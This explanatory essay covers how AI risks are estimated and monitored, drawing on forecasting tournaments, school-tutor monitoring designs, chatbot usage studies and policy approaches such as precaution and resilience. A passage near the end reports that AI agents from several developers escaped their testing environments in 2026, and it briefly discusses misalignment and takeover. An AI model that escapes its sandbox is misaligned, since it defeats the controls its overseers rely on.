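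The models assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help people compare risks and safeguards. The "current AI" in their results is also out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI thought that one of its models might have reached the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework.

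### How to judge a model before the harm happens

Analysts can check a flood model against centuries of flood records, but they have no similar record of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues' paper on open problems draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed alternatives. Analysts can check whether small changes in uncertain estimates reverse the conclusion, and they can build several models with different assumptions. If banks use two models that predict €50 million and €500 million of damage, but both rank better backups above faster repairs, the banks have good reason to buy the backups first.

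This works only if the models are wrong in different ways. Most current risk models treat their estimates as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues add that simulated experts could share the weaknesses of the AI systems they help assess. They also warn that risk models covering a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk, so a low total is weak evidence that a system is safe.

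The paper concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and leaves out job losses and bias. Risk modelling is easier when an attack has recognisable steps and a victim with measurable losses. An analyst could describe a chain of steps leading to the erosion of public trust, but would struggle to say when each step had happened or to put a value on the final harm.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

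Analysts can also ask people to forecast an outcome directly, without modelling every step. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to forecast their own models' abilities, but researchers have asked much broader questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers.

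The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, they gave 2.1% and 12%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, so the disagreement probably came from deeper assumptions about AI and society that a few new facts could not settle.

In 2025, the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred.

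| Question about AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

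Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases, so a single surprise doesn't prove a forecaster wrong. Four surprises would be much stronger evidence of error if the questions were independent, since the superforecasters' figures would then imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four events would happen. But the same advances in language models improved the results on all four questions, so the record is closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI progress than to four separate ones.

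Forecasters can't correct this simply by expecting every technology to move faster. In the same tournament, both groups expected far more progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air than took place.

### Surveys and a standing panel of experts

Surveys of AI researchers have also had trouble with forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) acknowledged that political experts in a long-term study had predicted events less accurately than crude statistical trends. It suggested that AI forecasts might be more accurate, because progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods and an average of many forecasts usually beats one person's. Its survey included some near-term milestones that could soon test the forecasts. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but chatbots were doing so by early 2023.

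The same survey's median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2061. In a 2023 survey, the median was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The researchers may have learned from recent progress or followed an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2047 date was 24 years away, which fits both explanations.

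Questioning the same people repeatedly helps to distinguish learning from habit. The Forecasting Research Institute began doing this in 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, repeated rounds may also help to identify which experts best adjust their forecasts to new evidence.

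### From AI progress to harm in society

A forecast of extinction from AI depends on more than the speed of AI progress, so people who underestimated that progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. For example, a superforecaster could reach 0.38% by giving a 25% chance that extremely capable AI will exist by 2100 and a 1.5% chance that such AI would then cause extinction. If the superforecaster learned that this AI was certain to arrive, the forecast would rise to only 1.5%, half of the experts' figure. The remaining disagreement is about what people and AI systems would do next, about which a mathematics test provides little evidence.

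In the tournament, participants who forecast the short-term questions more accurately were not noticeably more or less worried about long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't help determine whose view of those risks to trust.

Slower harms to society are even less like the questions that forecasters have answered, such as the score on a mathematics test by a given date. The effect of AI on workers' skills depends on how quickly employers adopt it, how schools respond and what governments allow, and people may still disagree about the effect after it has happened. Forecasters get little practice at such questions because the results take decades to arrive.

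Waiting until 2100 won't settle the largest disagreement either. The median superforecaster gave humanity a 99.6% chance of surviving until then, and the median expert gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03.

### Why make an explicit estimate at all?

Critics worry that such figures look more precise than they are. A manager may remember "€60 million" and forget the range, or use a favourable number to avoid paying for a safeguard. But a decision not to buy better backups also implies a judgement about the risk, and leaving that judgement unstated makes it harder to challenge. Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

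An explicit estimate can also be corrected. Suppose that, before any real outage, the banks hold ten surprise drills and the substitutes fail in six. If the analyst had given the original estimate of 0.3 as much weight as ten drills, the new estimate would be 0.45, and the expected loss would rise from €60 million to €90 million.

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert estimated a 0.3% yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030, but testing showed that an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025. Policymakers could still use the conditional estimates to see how much the result would raise the experts' estimate of the risk. The 1.5% is still a judgement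 about an event that has not happened, and a test of virology knowledge can't confirm it.

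## How can slow and cumulative harm be noticed while it is building up?

New evidence can correct an estimate of future harm, but only if somebody collects it. Victims usually complain after a data leak or a long outage, but a slow harm may produce no complaints, so somebody has to decide in advance what to measure and keep measuring it for years.

### Why incident reports miss gradual harm

Suppose all 60,000 pupils in a school system take a mathematics test every year, and the pass rate falls from 80% to 77% in the three years after the schools introduce an AI tutor. By then, 1,800 more pupils fail each year. But 12,000 would have failed anyway, so no individual pupil can show that the tutor was to blame. The harm didn't happen on a particular date, and a new curriculum or a shortage of teachers could also explain it. If the schools had introduced the test along with the tutor, nobody would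 know that the pass rate used to be higher.

Incident reporting works best when there is an event, a suspected cause and a normal state for comparison. A gradual decline in test results involves no single event and no clear cause, so it would probably not appear in the AI Incident Database or fit the OECD's definitions of an incident or a hazard.

Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. If recorded incidents double while AI use quadruples, the rate per use has halved, even though more people are suffering harm. The count can rise because journalists have become more interested in AI, or fall because a familiar kind of failure is no longer news.

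*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, recommends that companies and countries share incident reports, much as competing aircraft makers pool data on accidents. This would help reveal faults that each company sees only once or twice. But the agenda treats effects on education, work and political views as a separate problem, because they are diffuse and hard to study.

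### Setting up a monitoring system

The hypothetical school system can prepare before any pupil uses the tutor. It starts with one harm pathway, meaning the steps that lead to a particular harm. Here, pupils ask the tutor for answers, practise less, fail to master the material, and leave school without skills they need. "The effect of AI on education" would be too vague to measure.

The schools then choose a measurement for each step. The early ones are leading indicators, which should change before the main harm appears.

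| Step | Measurement | When it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils ask instead of trying | Share of exercises in which a pupil asks for help before attempting an answer | Within weeks | Some requests for help are good for learning |
| Pupils practise less | Time spent on each problem | Within a term | Pupils may simply have become faster |
| Pupils master less | Supervised tests without AI | Within a year | Many other things affect results |
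| School-leavers lack skills | Results in later courses and jobs | After several years | Too late to help those pupils |

The schools need several measurements because the quick ones are ambiguous and the convincing ones take time. If pupils spend less time on each problem but do as well as before in tests without AI, they may be learning more efficiently. If their test scores fall too, the schools have a reason to worry.

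Pupils' scores with the tutor's help are a poor substitute for tests without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's performance while using AI was systematically better than their later performance alone.

The schools need a baseline, so they should give the supervised test for at least two years before the launch, in case one year is unusual. They also need a comparison group, which they could create by introducing the tutor in 50 of the 100 schools, chosen at random, and in the other 50 two years later. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes a similar staggered introduction and following pupils through high school and beyond, but it has no results yet. Pupils in the comparison schools can still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the schools would learn what the tutor adds, but much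 less about how AI in general affects a generation of pupils.

Before the first results arrive, the schools should decide what level of results will trigger a review and which official must respond. Otherwise the tutor's supporters can excuse each bad result, and its critics can treat any small dip as proof of harm. The official needs a deadline and the power to act, for instance by limiting the number of hints or delaying the tutor's introduction elsewhere.

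### How many pupils does it take?

Researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A fall of 0.2 SD would move an average pupil from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance level, a simple trial needs roughly:

people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in SD)²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) takes 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 SD takes 1,600. Most existing studies are far smaller. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier review of 44 studies of AI and learning, of which 31 lasted eight weeks or less. The typical group had about 36 students, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.67 SD or larger. A gradual decline would probably be much smaller than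 that in its first few years.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments that show why a baseline matters. In the first, American adults worked on 12 fraction problems, with or without help from GPT-5, and then on three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the team excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers.

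The team therefore repeated the experiment, adding a short test before anyone had access to AI and using it to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), or 0.2 SD. The repeat had 585 usable participants, which gives only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

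School systems need larger samples, because pupils at the same school tend to have similar results. Suppose each of the 100 schools tests 100 pupils, and differences between schools account for a tenth of the variation in scores. The 10,000 pupils then provide about as much information as 920 pupils with independent results, so the schools could reliably detect an effect of about 0.19 SD. Testing all 60,000 pupils would lower that only to about 0.18 SD. Including more schools, or using earlier results to adjust for differences between schools, would help more.

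If the tutor lowered results by 0.05 SD a year, the effect would take almost four years to reach 0.19 SD. By then the comparison schools would have had the tutor for nearly two years. The school system would have to delay the tutor in those schools for longer or accept a less certain warning.

Suppose it chooses the less certain warning and holds a review whenever pupils with the tutor score at least 0.1 SD below the others.

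| True effect of the tutor | Chance that one test triggers a review | Chance that two tests in a row do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 SD lower | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 SD lower | 94% | 87% |

The figures in the last column are correct only if chance errors in one test are unrelated to those in the next. Waiting for a second bad result nearly eliminates false alarms, but it delays action by a year and misses more real declines. One bad test should be enough to start a review, which takes little effort, but withdrawing the tutor would disrupt lessons and should require stronger evidence.

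### A ten-year record of mathematics practice

A school system that can delay its own tutor still can't keep half its pupils away from every chatbot for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses a different comparison, drawn from the records of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

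The team analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025, using the roughly seven years before ChatGPT as a baseline. Some problems were written in words, so a student could paste them into a chatbot in seconds. Others required students to read and adjust a graph on the screen, which was harder to hand over to AI. Comparing the two would cancel out anything that affected both equally, such as a change in the student population.

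In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to time spent on graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change. Surveys, by contrast, had found little or no increase in the number of high school students who admitted to cheating with AI.

The students could have become faster at word problems, so the team looked at placement tests, which colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Relative response times fell by about 12% in unsupervised tests and did not fall in supervised ones. If the students had become faster, their times should have fallen under supervision too.

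To find out what students remembered, the team used only questions that the platform had assigned at random, which left 6,698 answers from supervised tests. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 53%, for example. In unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85%, so a college that looked only at those results would have thought its students were improving.

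Nearly three years of data after ChatGPT's release, from a platform with more than four million students a year, still gave only a rough estimate of the harm. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The estimate for college students' study time is more precise, with a range from 19% to 34%. Study time is a leading indicator, and such indicators are often easier to measure than the harm but weaker evidence of it.

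The cause also remains somewhat uncertain, because Rismanchian and colleagues never observed who used AI. Two causes together could have lowered supervised results and raised unsupervised ones, although the team argues that hardly anything except AI could do both. Students could have raised their unsupervised scores by using AI during those tests, while something else, such as weaker reading, lowered supervised scores on word problems. AI is still the more likely explanation, because reading would have had to start getting worse at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The data on study time and memory also came from separate datasets, so the team could not check whether the students who rushed were the ones who forgot.

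This comparison will become less useful as more students have AI agents that can read graphs and operate web pages. If AI does both kinds of homework, students could learn less from both while the gap between them stays the same.

### Slower learning, lost skill and better tutors

Losing a skill is different from never learning it, as when a student never learns to solve word problems. The difference matters for radiologists or pilots, who may have mastered a task before they began to rely on AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments such as those by Liu and colleagues do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. To establish it, researchers would have to test the same people before they relied on AI, after months of use, and again after a period without it. The harm would be much less serious if their skill returned after a week's practice.

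The design of the AI also makes a large difference. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 839 Turkish high school students. Those who practised with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 SD lower than the comparison group in an exam without it. Those who used a version instructed to act as a tutor scored about the same as the comparison group.

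Some AI tools improve learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), tools that instructors had designed for their own courses raised scores, mostly from supervised paper exams, by 0.32 SD, though the plausible range was wide (0.06 to 0.59 SD). The school system should therefore plan for good results as well as bad ones. If pupils who have used the tutor do clearly better than those in the comparison schools when tested without it, the comparison schools should get it sooner.

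### What current usage studies measure

Schools already test pupils, but few institutions regularly test adults' skills or independence. The best large datasets on how adults use AI belong to AI developers.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or that the person was handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about government surveillance. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day.

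A rate as low as 0.076% is sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly labeled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the rate. Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its answers were within one level on a four-level scale. That accuracy is reasonable for comparing subjects, such as relationships (where about 8% of conversations had moderate or severe potential) and software (under 1%), but less reassuring for counting rare cases. The team warns against treating the rates as precise.

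The study also couldn't follow one person through several conversations, so it would miss someone who asks for a little more help every month. It didn't measure skill loss, which the team counts as disempowering only if the skill is essential for understanding the world or acting on one's values.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied dependence more directly. In a representative survey of 2,028 people for AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The survey provides a useful baseline, but AISI would have to repeat it to find a trend.

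AISI also studied an outage at a companion chatbot service. While it lasted, users of an online forum about the service posted more than 30 times as many messages an hour as usual. Many described anxiety, restlessness or trouble sleeping. The forum attracts especially keen users, and some may only have wanted to know when the service would return, so the surge doesn't show how common dependence is. Still, outages are useful natural experiments because they affect all users at once, including people who would never volunteer for a study.

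Another measurement in the report could give early warning of a systemic risk. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI to financial services. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of new tools let AI take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. AISI counted published tools but didn't measure how often they were used, so the figures show what has become possible more than what is happening.

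The trends report deliberately leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". AISI had said earlier, in *Navigating the uncharted*, that it lacked reliable data on how people in different sectors use advanced AI and what effects this has.

### Privacy and control of the data

Limits on how long a company keeps conversations protect users, but they can also remove the baseline needed to detect a slow trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to look for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The team could not determine the cause. Anthropic had recently released new models, but the people who gave ratings may also have changed, or users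 may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A company could preserve a baseline by calculating the same few totals every month and keeping only those totals when it deletes the conversations.

Outsiders depend on what developers choose to release. Anthropic publishes its own studies, including the Economic Index, which Casper and Mindermann cite as an example of tracking how people use AI. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot that let three outside groups ask their own questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse its products, but could not stop them from publishing unwelcome results.

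The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages. They had tested the questions on a public collection of chats, but people use AI more casually in those chats, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories with the real data. The researchers could not easily find such errors without reading the conversations. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it.

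Casper and Mindermann propose wider "ecosystem monitoring", which would track how AI models, AI agents and AI-generated content spread and how developers use AI internally. The main obstacles they name to tracking use are privacy, the lack of systems for sharing findings, and the gap between knowing how people use AI and knowing how it affects them. That last gap is the hardest to close for skill loss. A developer can see that a student asked for 70 hints but not the student's exam result, while the school has the result but may not have the conversation. Without reading any conversations, the hypothetical schools could require the supplier to provide monthly totals for each pupil under a code number, match them to test results themselves, and publish only averages for large groups.

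Several developers would have to use the same definitions before anyone could add up their figures. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions, so other companies could run the same study. A regulator could ask them all to run it in the same week each year.

### When people aim at the indicator

An indicator such as user ratings can stop being informative once people have a reason to improve it. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that judged its chatbot by these ratings could mistake growing dependence for better service, and training the next model to earn higher ratings could make the problem worse.

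The team examined part of this danger using a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Repeatedly choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. So this kind of training may not create the problem, but it can't be relied on to remove it.

Schools can also distort their own indicators by tying rewards to them. If the tutor's supplier earned a bonus when fewer pupils asked for help before trying, it could block the hint button until the pupil typed something. Pupils would type any number, and the indicator would improve without them learning any more. Teachers whose pay depended on the supervised test might spend months drilling its most common questions.

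The school system can reduce this temptation by keeping payments and promotions separate from the monitoring results. It should also have someone other than the supplier run the test, and replace most of the questions every year. A few questions have to stay the same so that officials can compare one year with the next, and teachers and the supplier should never see those questions.

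## What can be done about risks that cannot be predicted?

The school system can monitor its pupils' skills because somebody has already thought of how an AI tutor might weaken them. For other risks, nobody can say confidently how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or even what form it would take. Governments and companies still have to decide whether to restrict AI, prepare for harm or wait.

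### Deep uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year because it has records of many past fires. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot reliably estimate probabilities or outcomes, or cannot agree on them. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) gives an example from cybersecurity. Researchers may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become across an economy. There is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and tests do not always predict how a system will behave once people use it. *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament (Rough, 2026), says that experts also disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

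When estimates of a risk's probability differ widely, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may not settle whether to act. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 billion and would prevent a loss of €20 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. If credible estimates range from 0.1% to 30%, supporters and opponents of the safeguard can each cite one that supports their position.

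Régis and colleagues call the result an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may spend money on a danger that does not exist or block something useful, but if it waits for proof, the proof may come too late to prevent the harm. Meanwhile, the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, so each year of waiting leaves more firms that would have to change if a problem emerged.

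### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, but usually they can do only one at a time. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

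Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, engineers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but so much depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the knowledge comes late because many effects appear only after people use a technology on a large scale. The loss of workers' skills fits this pattern, since nobody can observe it until many people rely on AI, and by then their employers may have stopped training beginners.

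Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little cost. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite the dilemma but neglect his other remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still work tolerably well when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. A hospital that followed this advice might use two AI suppliers, sign short contracts, and have some radiologists read scans without AI every week.

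Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars without first foreseeing the pollution. A slower, more flexible approach can also be the wrong choice when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure. Croy concludes that people need some ability to predict, and that they usually have some. They should therefore develop several versions of a new technology and make sure that at least some are easy to reverse.

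Croy's article includes a good test of this view. In 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted that by 2020 or shortly afterwards, students would hold intimate dialogues with a sophisticated computer tutor. He was almost right about the date, since chatbots capable of this appeared within about three years of 2020. But the passage Croy quotes contains no warning that students might let the tutor do their work.

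### Precaution

In its strict form, precaution means restricting an activity until there is evidence that it is safe. Governments treat new medicines this way, barring companies from selling them until they have been tested in trials. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a milder version that permits early action without requiring a ban. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

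The strict form works best when a trial can reveal the harm. Testers can find out before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether it will weaken public trust over fifteen years, because that evidence would have to come from millions of people using it. A rule that demanded such evidence in advance would amount to a permanent ban. A regulator could instead allow limited use and ask for evidence before each expansion, as the hypothetical school system does when it introduces its tutor in half the schools first.

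Restrictions can also prevent benefits that are hard to foresee. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Officials in the early 1990s could foresee this use much more easily than online banking and shopping, which came to rely on encryption after courts and later administrations removed most of the limits.

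Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do all three.

### Robust decision making

Analysts at RAND developed robust decision making for long-range problems such as water supply in a changing climate. They test each plan in many possible futures, often thousands on a computer, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them rather than the best plan for the most likely one. They then search for the conditions in which that plan fails, revise it and test it again.

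A small example for the AI tutor has three options and three possible futures. The figures are invented and show each option's gain or loss in each future over ten years, in millions of euros, compared with never using the tutor.

| Option | Tutor improves learning | Tutor makes little difference | Tutor slowly weakens skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in every school now | +100 | −10 | −120 |
| Wait for proof of safety | +20 | 0 | 0 |
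| Launch in half the schools, with yearly tests and a plan to withdraw | +70 | −15 | −30 |

The partial launch is not the best option in any of the three futures, but it is never more than €30 million behind the best. Launching everywhere could leave the schools €120 million behind, and waiting could leave them €80 million behind. An official who cared only about avoiding losses would still wait, because waiting is the only option that never loses money.

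The schools can choose without agreeing on exact probabilities. If they ignore the middle future, the partial launch has the highest expected value whenever the chance that the tutor helps is between about 38% and 75%. An optimist who says 70% and a sceptic who says 45% can therefore both support the partial launch.

The method covers only the futures somebody has included, and its results depend on the figures used. If experienced teachers had left and the schools could not replace them, the harm in the last column might be five times as large. The partial launch would then lose €150 million, and waiting would become the more robust choice.

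*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), compares countries across four futures between great abundance and catastrophe. AI brings large benefits in all four, but the damage from accidents and misuse varies. If one country gains €100 billion a year from AI and loses €60 billion to such damage, it ends up behind a slower country that gains €70 billion and loses €10 billion. Jackson argues that the ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents is more valuable in worse futures. The scenarios illustrate this but don't measure how large the advantage would be.

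Jackson expects accidents to continue even with good safeguards, and draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, and too fast for anyone to stop. Adding AI agents to power grids or payment systems makes those systems more complex and quicker to react.

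### The case for resilience

Resilience is the ability to limit damage, recover and adapt, whichever harm occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should prioritize it over nonproliferation, their term for keeping most people from getting dangerous AI abilities. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and the abilities of the best models become publicly available within months. To keep those abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict openly available models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers.

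Their proposals concern the places where an attack would do damage:

- Schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses would get help using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems.
- Security experts would earn rewards for reporting flaws in many more kinds of organisation than technology companies.
- Firms that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully, and officials would track access to dangerous materials.
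- Trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to discover which safeguards fail.

A government would also have to fund this work, set up early warning systems and pass information quickly to the people who need it. Most of the measures would help against attackers who do not use AI, so the money would not be wasted if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

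Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence comes from software security. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a person still had to turn the flaws most older tools found into attacks, whereas some AI agents can now carry out the whole attack. Finding a flaw is also quicker than repairing it. If criminals have the same tool as a hospital that needs six months to replace its old software, finding the weakness today gives the hospital limited protection.

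They accept part of this criticism. They do not expect a smooth transition, and they say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also say governments have done so little because resilience needs many agencies and organisations to work together for years, while an order to a few AI companies is quick and politically satisfying. This explanation is plausible, but it also counts against their proposal, which may fail in a country where these groups coordinate badly.

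Régis and colleagues present a similar approach from a short guide for policymakers, which three researchers wrote with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila. The guide proposes that governments reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to adapt as they learn more. Banks that share one AI provider, for example, might keep older fraud checks working, make sure that one bank's failure does not freeze payments at the others, and write contracts that let them change provider within weeks. Banks can take these steps without knowing whether an attack, a power cut or a software fault will cause the next outage.

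Recovery also takes money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that prevention alone is not enough because nobody can reliably predict AI's harms, and it examines how other industries pay victims. Vaccine injury programmes compensate people from a shared fund, and nuclear operators pay for accidents whether or not they were at fault. Such schemes could help people whom an AI system injures in an identifiable event. They are much less suited to slow harm, and Tran notes that insurers already struggle with gradual, widespread damage such as climate change.

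### Can governments set speculative risks aside?

In their original 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called a risk speculative if further research might show that the true risk is zero. For example, astronomers once gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. The essay classed as speculative the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues aims that conflict with human interests, but not the risk of nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether a war will happen.

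The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress in AI, rejects the distinction in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On one forecasting site, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were between 16% and 40%. The original essay also took the erosion of social trust seriously, although nobody can be sure whether AI will weaken or strengthen it.

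The AI Futures Project argues that even if the distinction held, uncertainty about a danger would be no reason to act as if it were absent. Its example is early March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a disaster, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. If cases double every four days, a government that waits 30 days for better evidence faces about 180 times as many cases.

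The reply is less convincing as a criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies. They did not tell governments to ignore catastrophic misalignment, and the AI Futures Project admits that it inferred this advice. They recommended resilience because policymakers cannot know which kind of future they face, and they accept in their 2026 essay that precaution is sometimes justified. They and their critics mainly disagree about how much a government should burden people to prevent a harm whose probability nobody knows.

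In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of their testing environments. Capable systems can therefore get past real controls, which was a more theoretical concern when the original essay appeared, though these incidents do not show that an AI would try to take power from people.

### A century of early warnings

The alarm over COVID-19 proved correct, but a critic could point to a false alarm, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which the AI Futures Project itself mentions. The best-known attempt to learn from many warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked experts on 14 hazards to find the first warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs.

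Governments sometimes acted long after the first warnings. According to the European Environment Agency, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The agency thinks governments hesitate partly because the costs of prevention are visible and immediate and fall on known people, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread more widely. The agency published a second volume in 2013 with 20 case studies. Five of them show the benefits of responding quickly, according to PreventionWeb.

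Neither volume can show how often early warnings are right, because the agency mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real. If scientists issued 1,000 warnings and only 50 were correct, a report on 14 of those 50 would contain only correct warnings, even though 95% of all the warnings were false.

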